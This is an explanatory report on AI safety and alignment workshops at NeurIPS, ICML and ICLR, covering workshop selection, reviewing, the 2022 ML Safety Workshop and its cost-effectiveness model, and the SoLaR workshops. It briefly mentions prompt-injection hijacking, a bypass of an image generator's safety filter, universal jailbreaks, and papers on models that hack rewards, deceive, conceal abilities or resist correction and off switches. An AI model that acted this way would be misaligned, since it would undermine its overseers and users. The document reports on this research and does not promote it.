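# Safety workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as venues for independent alignment research

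## How workshops at machine-learning conferences work

NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) are the large annual meetings of machine-learning researchers. Each has a main conference, a fully reviewed track whose accepted papers count as formal publications, and a set of workshops. A workshop is a one-day event on one theme, run by volunteers whose proposal the conference has accepted. The organisers usually put out their own call for papers. The papers they accept, called workshop papers, go through a lighter review than main-conference papers and may be short or unfinished.

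AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and is part of the wider field of AI safety. Much of this work happens inside AI companies and universities. Independent alignment research is done outside them, at nonprofits, by unaffiliated people, or in fellowships. Fellowships, such as MATS, are fixed-term programmes that pair newer researchers with mentors for a research project. "Independent" refers only to the researcher's own affiliation, so a fellow whose mentor works at an AI company still counts.

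Workshops suit researchers on fellowships, whose projects have a fixed end date and often produce one result rather than enough for a full paper. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, by Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, encourages every workshop to open a track for short papers, partly to reach "potential authors outside the ML conference publication circuit".

The conference first chooses which workshops to host, and each workshop's organisers then choose papers. Authors take part only in the paper selection, but whether they have a suitable workshop to submit to depends on which ones the conference has accepted.

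### The main conference for comparison

The main conferences accept about a quarter of submissions. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661, or 26.6%. The NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 in 2025, or 24.52%, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). ICLR (2026) reported 5,355 acceptances, a rate of 27.4%.

The ICLR acceptance rate is a share of all 19,525 valid submissions, including 5,042 that authors withdrew and 779 that the chairs desk-rejected, meaning that they rejected the papers for breaking a rule without judging their merits. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, 38.9% were accepted. Anyone comparing a workshop's acceptance rate with a conference's has to check which papers each rate includes.

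ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, roughly four for every valid submission. Authors could respond during a discussion period, and area chairs, the senior reviewers who weigh the reviews of each paper, then recommended a decision. The process also has failures. In the 2026 round, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, and released the names of authors and reviewers. ICLR froze the discussion, reset scores to their values before authors had replied, and gave every paper a new area chair. Main-conference review is still much more extensive than workshop review, but it is a noisy standard for judging workshops.

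### How the conferences choose workshops

Getting a workshop accepted at NeurIPS has become harder. In 2022, the conference accepted 63 of 106 proposals, including 15 for online events (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*). For 2026, it accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals (NeurIPS, 2026). Proposals have more than quadrupled in four years, while places have grown by about 60%.

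| Conference | Proposals considered | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59.4% |
| ICLR 2026 | 135 | 40 | 29.6% |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 17.8% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22.5% |

At ICML in 2026, a workshop proposal was less likely to be accepted than a main-conference paper. The comparison is loose, since an ICML proposal is two pages long and a paper can take a year, but organisers can't count on a place. The main constraint is space. ICLR based its limit of 40 workshops on the rooms available at the venue in Rio de Janeiro.

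The three conferences select workshops differently, and NeurIPS comes closest to ordinary peer review. Its workshop chairs invited 1,021 reviewers, recruited 353, and assigned at least two to each proposal. The chairs then summarised the reviews and made the final choice, aiming for a balance of research areas as well as quality. They accepted 48 workshops for Sydney, 28 for Paris and 26 for Atlanta, with acceptance rates between 21.5% and 25.4%. New rules in 2026 limited each workshop to eight organisers and each person to two proposals.

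Neu and Paquette (2026), the ICML workshop chairs, explain in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they chose the workshops themselves, without outside reviewers. One chair read each proposal and dropped it for any shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers or a vague division of labour among the organisers. This left about 70 proposals. The chairs grouped these by topic, compared them side by side, reread them all and settled the list over several video calls. They say that all 70 would have made good workshops and that the final cut to 44 depended partly on their "personal taste as scientists", so a rejection at that stage is very weak evidence about a proposal's quality. Proposals on crowded topics fared worst. At least 60 titles contained some variation of "agentic AI", and only a handful of those were accepted.

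At ICLR, each proposal received at least three reviews from a pool of 74 reviewers, who checked it against a list of hard requirements. The chairs then weighed the high-ranking proposals for variety of topics, speakers and organisers. The list included support for a "Tiny Paper" track, which Araujo and colleagues describe as a place for a test of a simple unpublished idea, a modest but self-contained theoretical result, a follow-up experiment, or a re-analysis of someone else's paper. Short fellowship projects tend to produce work of this kind. The track is listed under hard constraints, but the text only "encourages" organisers to set one up, so it is unclear whether a proposal without one would fail the check.

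None of the conferences reserves places for returning workshops. NeurIPS and ICLR tell organisers that belonging to a series neither helps nor hinders an application. ICML advised applicants that a first or perhaps second edition is more likely to succeed, because the conference wants to give new people and themes a turn. Neu and Paquette write that in practice they decided case by case whether to readmit an established team or give the topic to a new one. The final list includes two workshops in their third edition.

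The same ICML call gives "AI Safety" as an example of a topic that is too broad and "will not likely distinguish your proposal from other proposals". It suggests "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts" instead. Organisers who want a general safety workshop therefore have a reason to propose a narrower topic, or at least use a narrower title.

### How workshops choose papers

Once a workshop is accepted, its organisers review submissions under a few rules set by the conference. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) requires workshops that take papers to handle them on OpenReview and send decisions by 29 September. It recommends recruiting enough reviewers for each paper to get three reviews without anyone reading more than three papers. Organisers may not assess submissions from their own institution, and people with a personal conflict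 of interest, such as an organiser's PhD student, may not submit at all. This also seems to bar fellows from submitting to a workshop their mentor helps run, which could matter in a field this small.

Beyond that, practice varies a lot, as three calls from 2025 and 2026 illustrate.

The Actionable Interpretability Workshop (2025), at ICML, invited work on putting interpretability (the study of how models arrive at their outputs) to practical use. Authors could send a short paper of up to four pages or a long one of up to eight, not counting references and appendix. The deadline was 19 May and decisions were due a month later. The Philosophy Meets Machine Learning workshop (2026), also at ICML, took only four-page papers and allowed itself 20 days, from 11 May to 31 May. (ICML had earlier published 15 May as the decision deadline for all its workshops, so either the conference moved the date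 or this workshop missed it by more than two weeks.)

ResponsibleFM (2025), a NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible and trustworthy foundation models, accepted papers of up to nine pages. Submissions were due on 3 November and decisions on 7 November. Four days is enough time for reviewers to check that papers are on topic and not obviously wrong, but not to rerun code or work through proofs for the whole pool of submissions. Reviewers may have started early on papers that arrived early, but acceptance on that schedule is still weak evidence that a paper's results are correct. The keynote speakers included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, but prominent speakers don't imply thorough review. A CV entry for a workshop paper doesn't show the speakers' standing or the depth of review.

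All three calls specify double-blind review, so authors remove their names and affiliations and don't learn who the reviewers are. This is one of the system's more valuable features for independent researchers, because a reviewer who can't see an affiliation can't mark a paper down for lacking one. The protection is partial if a draft is already online under the author's name.

Workshops usually omit the rebuttal, the stage at which authors answer their reviews before the decision. The Actionable Interpretability Workshop told authors that there would be none, and ResponsibleFM had hardly any time for one. At a main conference, the authors or another reviewer may correct a reviewer who misreads a paper, but at a workshop without rebuttals the misreading goes uncorrected, whether it made the review too harsh or too generous.

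Zamzmi and colleagues state that all NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, meaning that they do not appear in formal proceedings and authors can later submit the same work to a conference or journal. The three calls include the same rule for their own workshops. An archival paper is published in permanent proceedings as the version of record, which normally rules out publishing it again. Some workshops elsewhere are archival, but non-archival publication is the usual arrangement at these conferences.

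Many workshops also accept papers that are under review elsewhere, as ResponsibleFM and the philosophy workshop did. An author can therefore send a manuscript to a main conference, submit it to a workshop while waiting for a decision, present it there as a poster and still publish it formally afterwards. Apart from travel, this has almost no drawbacks for the author.

A workshop's accepted papers can therefore range from a four-page first attempt to a nearly finished conference paper. They can also include papers that the main conference has already accepted. The Actionable Interpretability Workshop, for example, ran a separate track for papers from the ICML main conference, and its organisers checked those papers only for relevance. Policies on previously accepted work differ. NeurIPS wants no main-conference work in its 2026 workshops and no work already published at another machine-learning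 venue, while the philosophy workshop made an exception for papers recently accepted outside machine learning. An outsider who hasn't read the call can't tell from "accepted at a workshop" how finished a paper was or who had checked it.

Workshops mostly keep rejections private. ResponsibleFM and the philosophy workshop, for example, make only accepted papers public and don't release the reviews. This spares newcomers embarrassment, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how good the reviewing was.

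AI-written papers are a newer issue, and the rules for them are unsettled. ICLR lets a workshop admit AI systems as primary authors or reviewers if the proposal explains their role and the human oversight. It bans AI-generated work from the tiny and short tracks because those tracks are meant to bring people in. The philosophy workshop permits language models only as a writing aid.

### Safety and interpretability in the 2026 programmes

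Each of the three conferences accepted several workshops in 2026 where an alignment researcher could plausibly submit work. The table lists the clearest cases by title. The NeurIPS workshops will take place on 11 and 12 December in Sydney and on 12 and 13 December in Paris and Atlanta, but their deadline for deciding on papers has passed.

| Conference | Safety, alignment and governance | Interpretability |
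| --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR, Rio de Janeiro, April | Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond; Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems; Lifelong Agents: Learning, Aligning, Evolving | Principled Design for Trustworthy AI: Interpretability, Robustness, and Safety Across Modalities |
| ICML, Seoul, July | Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild; Technical AI Governance Research; Pluralistic Alignment; Failure Modes in Agentic AI | Mechanistic Interpretability; 2nd Workshop on Compositional Learning: Safety, Interpretability, and Agents |
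| NeurIPS, three cities, December | Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild; Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems; Foundations of Language Model Security; Trustworthy AI Evaluation | Interpretability as a Science; Interpretability for Discovery; Interpreting Agent Behavior |

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's weights and internal activations to learn how it computes its outputs. Pluralistic alignment is the study of how a system should serve people whose values conflict. The Agents in the Wild workshops cover what goes wrong when agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, take irreversible actions.

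Workshop titles are only a rough guide to where alignment work fits. The Representational Alignment workshop at ICLR compares the internal representations of artificial and biological neural systems, which is a different subject. Other ICLR workshops had room for alignment work even though their titles didn't mention it. The Principled Design workshop listed mechanistic interpretability and the auditing of models' reasoning traces among its topics. "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop for negative results, invited work on alignment stress tests. A workshop on recursive self-improvement (AI systems that modify themselves to become more capable) included how to govern that process.

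Safety seems to be doing fine as a subject at these conferences, but individual workshops come and go. NeurIPS 2022 had a Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, held online. NeurIPS 2026 has no workshop by that name, and none named for mechanistic interpretability or socially responsible language modelling, both of which have had their own workshops. The published lists include only accepted workshops, so they don't show whether the earlier teams applied and were rejected, changed their title or didn't apply. Agents in the Wild was accepted at all three conferences within a single year.

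This uncertainty makes it hard for researchers to plan. Going by the published timetables, organisers learned that their workshops had been accepted about five weeks before the suggested paper deadline at ICML, seven weeks before it at NeurIPS and almost nine weeks before it at ICLR. Someone starting a six-month project can't know which workshops will exist when it ends. It makes sense to write for several related workshops and to treat the April, July and December conferences as three chances a year. A narrow topic is riskier than a broad one because there may be no other suitable workshop if the obvious one isn't held again.

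A workshop's reputation may also be less stable from year to year than a journal's, because a new team can take over the topic, and even a returning team can change the page limits, reviewers and timetable. To judge what an acceptance was worth, readers have to look up the workshop for that particular year.

Attending is also difficult for people without an employer to pay for it. NeurIPS requires its 2026 workshops to be in person and allows at most an hour of remote presentation, for emergencies. ICML sold out of in-person registrations for the first time in 2026, with 20,456 people attending as the conference opened. It had promised to hold back some registrations for workshop contributors if it sold out, but they still had to travel to Seoul.

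ICLR has limited submissions to its 2027 conference to 20 papers per author, and to one paper for "new authors", a category based on publication history. A first-time author with two papers can therefore submit only one to ICLR, which makes a workshop a more natural venue for the other.

### FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI, an AI-safety research organisation, runs Alignment Workshops that are easy to confuse with conference workshops. It often holds them alongside the big conferences, but NeurIPS and ICML neither select them nor include them in their workshop programmes. One took place on 1 and 2 December 2025, immediately before NeurIPS (FAR.AI, *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, 2025), and another in Seoul on 6 July 2026, the day ICML opened there.

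The San Diego programme consisted of expert talks, group discussions and one-to-one conversations, with speakers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several universities. The Seoul event was off the record by default, according to FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), which suits frank discussion but not publication. Neither event offered a way to publish a reviewed paper.

Organisers select people instead. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, Lim (2026) describes applying to the March 2026 London edition as a newcomer from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge. Applicants had to write an expression of interest describing their experience, their goals for the event and whom they hoped to meet. Lim estimates that about 15% of the fellows who applied were invited. This estimate covers only one fellowship, and Lim knew of only about four fellows who got in, so it can't be generalised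 to the whole series.

An invitation of this kind may well be harder to get than a workshop acceptance, but it shows something different, namely that the organisers thought the person worth having there. Lim got criticism out of it. Two people independently pointed Lim to the same researcher, who had worked on the same problem for longer and went through the project as if reviewing a paper.

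## The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022

NeurIPS hosted the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety online on 9 December 2022. It was a general safety workshop, the kind that ICML's 2026 call discourages. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, ran it as one of several programmes meant to draw machine-learning researchers into safety work. The Center later published a numerical estimate of how much good the workshop had done, which is unusual for a workshop.

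The workshop's four themes follow the research agenda in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. Robustness means designing systems that withstand adversaries and unusual situations. Monitoring means detecting malicious use and discovering unexpected model behaviour. It includes interpretability, anomaly detection and the search for trojans, which are hidden behaviours that appear only under particular conditions. Alignment, in the workshop's sense, means building models that represent hard-to-specify human values and pursue them safely, including agents that accept correction. Systemic safety means using machine learning, for example in cyberdefence, to address wider risks in how people handle and deploy AI.

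Much of this was already ordinary machine-learning research. An author could submit a paper on robustness without holding any view on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### Prizes and accepted papers

The organisers of the one-day workshop offered $100,000 in prizes. Half was for the best papers, and half was for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk from AI, which they could do in an appendix. These analyses had to engage with existing arguments for existential risk or with strategies for reducing it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) had published a guide to such analysis in June, before the submission deadline of 30 September. The guide starts from hazard analysis and systems safety, which are established methods for managing large and dangerous processes.

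The existential-risk prizes were a fairly direct way to get researchers to read arguments they would otherwise have skipped. They also made it easy to appear concerned, since an author with a finished robustness paper could add a few pages and compete for the money. The Center doesn't seem to have published a list of the winners, so outsiders can't easily check how demanding the judges were.

According to AE Studio's *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, the workshop accepted over a hundred papers, and ten of them received best-paper awards. An equal split of the prize money would have been $5,000 each. The workshop doesn't seem to have published the number of submissions, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

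AE Studio, a commercial software consultancy, was one of the award winners. *Ignore Previous Prompt*, by its employees Perez and Ribeiro (2022), showed how users can hijack a language model with simple written instructions. Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, all of Oxford's computer science department, won another award for a way to train agents to finish a task without causing side effects (University of Oxford, *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*). AE Studio lists MIT, DeepMind and Berkeley among the other winners' institutions. A consultancy could evidently compete with them, but the known winners are little evidence of how nonprofits, fellows or unaffiliated researchers fared.

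The accepted papers covered a wide range of subjects. One team got around the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which blocked only 17 concepts. Another tested debate, a proposed method for helping people judge AI systems' answers, and found that it didn't help people answer questions more accurately. A third found the parts of a language model that identify the indirect object of a sentence. Readers can judge all three results without taking a position on existential risk.

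### Was it the first to discuss existential risk?

The organisers wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risks. That seems right if read narrowly, but these conferences had hosted safety workshops since at least 2016, and researchers had argued about superintelligence in front of a NeurIPS audience in 2015.

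The 2015 event was Algorithms Among Us, a symposium at NIPS (the conference's abbreviation until 2018). The official description, Imperial College London's *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), lists privacy, military robotics, employment and liability as the main topics. But one of the three panels was about timelines to general AI, according to *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015) by Viktoriya Krakovna, a safety researcher who had helped organise the symposium.

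Conn (2015) reports in *The AI Wars* that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, reminded the audience that a superintelligent AI would be the last invention humans ever had to make. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. Shane Legg of DeepMind wanted research on containing and interrupting AI systems, and on formalising thought experiments such as Bostrom's.

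This is nearly a counterexample, but it was a symposium, which was a separate format from a workshop. It presented the subject to an audience through talks and panels, and researchers could not submit papers to it.

Alignment researchers had a workshop venue from 2016, when Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild ran at ICML in June with a call for papers by Steinhardt (*CfP*, 2016). It ran again at NIPS that December and at ICML in 2017. The organisers presented it as a workshop on dependable engineering. The NeurIPS and ICML descriptions, both titled *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, give self-driving cars and surgical assistants as the reasons reliability matters.

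Some of the papers were about more distant problems. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, picks out one on agents with an incentive to manipulate the process by which they learn their goals, and another on whether robots should have off switches. The December edition had 29 papers, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge co-sponsored it.

The title of the NIPS 2017 workshop *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* referred to the long-term problem. In the workshop description, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues ask how to build systems that reliably do what their users intend and whose behaviour fits the values of society at large. They give the example of agents that "hack" their reward function, scoring well without doing the intended task. They don't mention existential risk. The talks had technical titles, such as Leike's *Learning Reward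 Functions* (2017) and Goodfellow's *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*. Participants may well have discussed extinction, but the organisers didn't advertise the subject.

Krakovna also co-organised the Safe ML workshop at ICLR 2019, partly to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers together. About 100 people came. Of the 35 accepted papers, 14 were about adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) and only five were about long-term safety or value alignment. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) attributes this imbalance to the submissions, since half of the near-term ones were on adversarial examples.

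This record may help explain the 2022 prizes. A broad call for safety papers mostly attracts work that machine-learning researchers are already doing, so organisers who want papers on long-term risk have to ask for them specifically or pay for them. The Center's approach was new in doing both. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-organised several of the earlier workshops, also co-wrote the Center's roadmap, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

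### The Center's estimate of the workshop's value

In 2023 the Center published models of the cost-effectiveness of several of its programmes, including the workshop. It measured benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of research on adversarial robustness by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. Work by other people or on other topics counts for more or less.

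For each participant, the analysts estimated the QARYs produced over the next 60 years with the programme, and subtracted the QARYs the same person would have produced without it. The formula for one person is:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of work by this type of researcher relative to an hour of work by a research scientist. Relevance is the value of an hour spent on a topic relative to an hour spent on adversarial robustness. For instance, the Center gave research on trojans a relevance of 10 and gave 0 to topics it thought had little to do with safety.

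The analysts started with a hypothetical programme that spends $100,000 on 100 identical people. Everyone does research full-time for 60 years, and every factor except relevance is 1. The programme raises the average relevance of their work from 0 to 0.01. Each person therefore produces 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs instead of none, and the group produces 60, or 600 per million dollars. The total is large because the small change in relevance applies to 100 people for their entire careers.

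The analysts then replaced these simple assumptions with estimates for the real programmes, one group at a time. The table gives the running total for the workshop and for the ML Safety Social, a meetup at the same conference.

| Estimates added | Workshop, QARYs | Social, QARYs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costs and number of participants | 340 | 180 |
| Type of researcher | 710 | 400 |
| Ability and relevance of topics | 5,200 | 2,100 |
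| Productivity, staying in AI, time discount | 360 | 150 |

The first workshop figure is still based on 0.6 QARYs per person, which implies about 570 participants. The Center's estimate of roughly $200 per participant gives a similar number, about 550. Participants include authors and anyone who watched at least one complete presentation. The analysts called their attendance counts very rough.

In the next step, a professor counts as ten scientists, while an engineer or a current PhD student counts as a tenth of one. A student's expected weight rises to about 0.67 after the PhD because some students become scientists or professors. This step roughly doubles the total because professors are weighted so heavily. If a professor counted as one scientist, nobody would count for more than one, so the total at this stage couldn't exceed 340 and the final estimate would be at most about half as large.

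Giving professors a tenfold weight isn't absurd, since they choose their students' topics and may influence a whole group. But the workshop's estimated value then depends heavily on how many professors watched a talk online, and on whether watching it affected them as much as it did everyone else.

The increase from 710 to 5,200 comes entirely from relevance, because the analysts left everyone's ability at the average. It implies that the workshop raised participants' relevance by about 0.07 on average, consistent with the Center's description of the long-term effect as around 0.05 to 0.1. The analysts thought that writing an existential-risk analysis for a prize, together with the usual influence of a workshop, could plausibly have moved authors slightly towards more relevant topics. They expected a very slight shift among people who only attended.

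The average gain of 0.07 is equivalent to about four of the 550 participants (0.7%) moving permanently from topics of relevance 0 to topics of relevance 10. This assumes the four are typical participants, since a single professor outweighs many students. The estimate should double if the workshop changed the careers of eight such people, and fall to almost nothing if it changed nobody's. Distinguishing four career changes from none would require following up with the participants, and the Center hadn't surveyed them.

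The last step cuts the total by a factor of about 14, mostly through the time discount. The analysts discounted the value of research by 20% for each year of delay, compounded annually. At that rate, 60 years of steady work are worth about as much as four and a half years of work done today. They reasoned that young research fields often grow exponentially, so people who join early have more influence on the field's direction. They acknowledged the opposing view that the most useful safety work has to wait for more advanced models. The discount rate matters much less for comparing the workshop with the social, because both were assumed to start affecting research at the same time.

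### The social and a cheaper workshop

The final estimates make the workshop look like a bargain compared with paying for research directly, but expensive compared with a party.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Hypothetical workshop with $75,000 less in prizes | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
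| Hypothetical funding of a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Hypothetical funding of a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social was a two-hour event at the New Orleans convention centre. It cost about $15 per participant. Trustworthy ML Resources' *NeurIPS 2022* lists David Krueger and Orpheus Lummis as its hosts. The Center estimated that the social was nearly nine times as cost-effective as the workshop, but it would be hard to scale up, so the Center didn't conclude that it should drop workshops.

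The comparison with the hypothetical workshop is more useful to organisers because it isolates the effect of the prize money. The extra $75,000 adds 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per million dollars, while the first $35,000 yields about five times as much per dollar. So even on the Center's own figures, most of the prize money added relatively little. However, the model cannot account for any prestige that a large prize adds to a workshop, and the analysts relied partly on intuition to link prize money to the number of entries.

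For the two funding rows, the analysts assume a researcher with ten times the average ability working on trojans. They still estimate that the workshop was about 19 times as cost-effective as paying such a scientist for a year. A gap that large is a good reason to check the inputs carefully. It exists because the workshop spread its cost over hundreds of people and the analysts credited each of them with a small change that lasted for years.

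### Objections to the estimate

The results in the Center's post for the workshop and the social relied heavily on how many "conversions" each had produced, meaning researchers who moved to more relevant topics. In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Daniel Filan said he couldn't find an explanation of where those numbers came from.

The analysts replied that they had asked practitioners with direct experience of the programmes which topics they thought participants worked on before and after, then multiplied these guesses by the Center's own judgements of each topic's relevance. They agreed this was far from perfect and said they would want to survey participants in future. They also argued that conversions mattered little for ranking the programmes, because the assumed effects on research topics differed only by a factor of about two, while cost per participant differed by a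 factor of about 20.

Filan wasn't persuaded, and still had no strong sense of why the practitioners believed their numbers. The method might help the Center turn its intuitions into decisions, Filan wrote, but it wasn't obviously much use to anyone else. Filan also objected that the defence of the rankings depended on the point in dispute, since the order could change completely if workshops produced a hundred times as many conversions as socials, or the reverse. I think Filan was right on both points, because the small difference between programmes was itself one of the practitioners' guesses.

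Another reader went through the code for the social and thought the analysts had assumed that attending raised people's average relevance by about 25%, from 0.206 to 0.257. That seemed to the reader like a lot for one event. The reader also suspected that the attendance figures were inconsistent, since one part of the calculation used 400 people and another implied about 312, but wasn't sure they had read the code correctly.

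The relevance weights are just as open to dispute. The Center also modelled the Trojan Detection Challenge, a $65,000 prize competition, and got 26 QARYs. It got 490 QARYs for a hypothetical $50,000 competition on power aversion, or getting AI systems not to seek power. The two competitions differed only in prize money and topic, and the Center gave power aversion a relevance of 100, compared with 10 for trojan detection. The analysts noted that two plausible views of relevance could lead to results more than a thousand times apart.

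The Center was also assessing its own programme. It commissioned the models, chose the relevance weights and relied on people with experience of running such events, who had good reason to hope the events worked. Hendrycks gave the analysts some guidance at the start and did a few checks near the end. In the Center's favour, it published the code, called the analysis a starting point and reported that a cheaper workshop would have been better value. I'd still treat the figure of 360 QARYs as a summary of the Center's beliefs about its workshop and very weak evidence of the workshop's effects.

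Even if the figure were right, it would be a poor measure of the workshop's value as a place to present research. The analysts assumed that authors' work for the workshop was about as relevant as what they would have done anyway, so the hundred or more accepted papers add almost nothing to the total. Almost all of the estimated benefit comes from people changing topics afterwards. Someone already doing alignment research full-time at a nonprofit or on a fellowship has no need to change topic, so they add little to the total, even if they gained a lot from the reviews, the audience or the line on their CV.

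## The Socially Responsible Language Modelling workshops, 2023 to 2025

The workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) accepted alignment papers without asking authors to be interested in existential risk. The organisers of the 2022 workshop had offered prizes for discussing that risk. SoLaR's 2024 and 2025 calls for papers list safety and alignment alongside bias, privacy, labour markets and regulation, and don't mention existential risk. The workshop ran at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), a younger and much smaller conference.

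### Two communities at one workshop

The organisers made the workshop broad deliberately. In the workshop description, NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024), they say they want dialogue between AI safety researchers and the FATE community, which works on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. They also want to connect technical researchers with people in policy. FATE researchers mostly study harms that deployed systems already cause, such as discrimination, while many safety researchers worry more about what future systems will be able to do. The two groups test the same models, often with similar methods, but some people in each group think the other is working on the wrong problem.

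NeurIPS's description of the first edition, *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023), was vaguer. It invited work from philosophy, law and policy and listed safety among the workshop's values, but didn't name the two communities.

Each NeurIPS edition had 12 organisers, four more than NeurIPS allowed in 2026, and six people organised both. One of the six was David Krueger, a co-host of the 2022 ML Safety Social. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, Krueger says the primary goal of their work is to increase "AI existential safety". The 2023 team also included Samuel Bowman, an alignment researcher, and Su Lin Blodgett, who studies bias in language technology. Yejin Choi and Maarten Sap, who work on social norms and bias in language models, joined in 2024.

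The speakers were similarly mixed. In 2023 Deborah Raji spoke about assessing real-world harms, the economist Anton Korinek about economic disruption, and Andy Zou about universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get many different models to ignore their safety training. The 2024 panel discussed whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing more capable, general-purpose language models. According to SoLaR's programme, the panellists were Yoshua Bengio, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell and Jeff Clune, who works on open-ended learning. The panel was probably the most direct attempt in either year to get the two communities to discuss a disagreement.

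SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024) has nine main topics, and safety researchers could submit under several of them. One covers safety, robustness and alignment, another covers auditing and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and a third includes interpretability. The suggested reading includes both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known ethical critique of large language models, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*.

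### Submission rules and reviewing

The 2024 and 2025 rules were almost identical. Authors could submit up to five pages, plus references and an appendix, and the organisers encouraged them to add a statement on the work's social impact. Review was double-blind, with at least two reviewers per paper, and authors could see their reviews. The organisers welcomed works in progress, position papers and policy papers.

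Submissions went into one of two tracks with separate reviewers. The technical track was for experiments, algorithms and mathematical theory. The sociotechnical track was for policy proposals, qualitative studies and conceptual work, roughly what an author might send to an AI ethics conference. Having separate reviewers helps people at governance nonprofits, whose papers might otherwise go to reviewers who expect an experiment.

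Accepted papers were non-archival, according to SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2025), and could be under review at a main conference at the same time. Scientific papers already published in an archival venue were ineligible, but the organisers made an exception for non-scientific papers from outside the main machine-learning venues. A published law article could therefore be submitted to SoLaR.

| Edition | Submission deadline | Decisions | Workshop | Accepted papers | Spotlights |
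| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | 16 December | 60 | 16 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 14 September | 9 October | 14 December | 71 | 6 |
| COLM 2025 | 27 June, after an extension | 24 July | 10 October | 25 | None listed |

The only date available for 2023 is 29 September, which NeurIPS (2023) suggested to all its workshops. In the later editions, reviewers and organisers had 25 and 27 days, which is enough to read a five-page paper properly and far more than the four days ResponsibleFM allowed.

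The organisers don't seem to have published the number of submissions for any edition, so all three acceptance rates are unknown. A SoLaR spotlight was a considerably stronger distinction in 2024 than in 2023. About one in twelve accepted papers received one in 2024, compared with more than a quarter the year before. All six spotlight papers in 2024 also got a ten-minute talk, while only three of the 16 in 2023 got a talk, each lasting five minutes.

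Four of the 131 accepted papers had organisers as authors. Alan Chan was an author of three in 2023, including a spotlight paper, written with Krueger and others, on the hazards of letting anyone fine-tune downloadable models. In 2024 four organisers co-wrote a paper on a safety-moderation system. This isn't evidence of favouritism, since reviewers didn't see authors' names. But it isn't public who made the final decisions on these papers, so the spotlight may not be an outside endorsement.

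### How much of the programme was about alignment?

Nearly everything at SoLaR was about making language models better behaved in some sense, so a count of "safety papers" would depend almost entirely on the definition. The table below instead counts the narrower category of papers about loss of control. A paper is included if its title concerns models that deceive people, conceal abilities or messages, exploit their reward or resist training, or if its title concerns tests of a model's self-awareness, autonomy or capabilities as an agent. For comparison, the table also counts titles about social bias, fairness or stereotypes.

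| Edition | Accepted papers | Loss of control | Bias, fairness or stereotypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 60 | 2 | 8 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 71 | 12 | 8 |
| COLM 2025 | 25 | 0 | 2 |

Titles are only a rough guide, and a more generous reader would include a few more papers. In 2023, for example, one team proposed a monitor for testing agents safely on the open internet, and another built a variant of the board game *Diplomacy* to measure how well models cooperate. Including such papers would not remove the large swing between editions.

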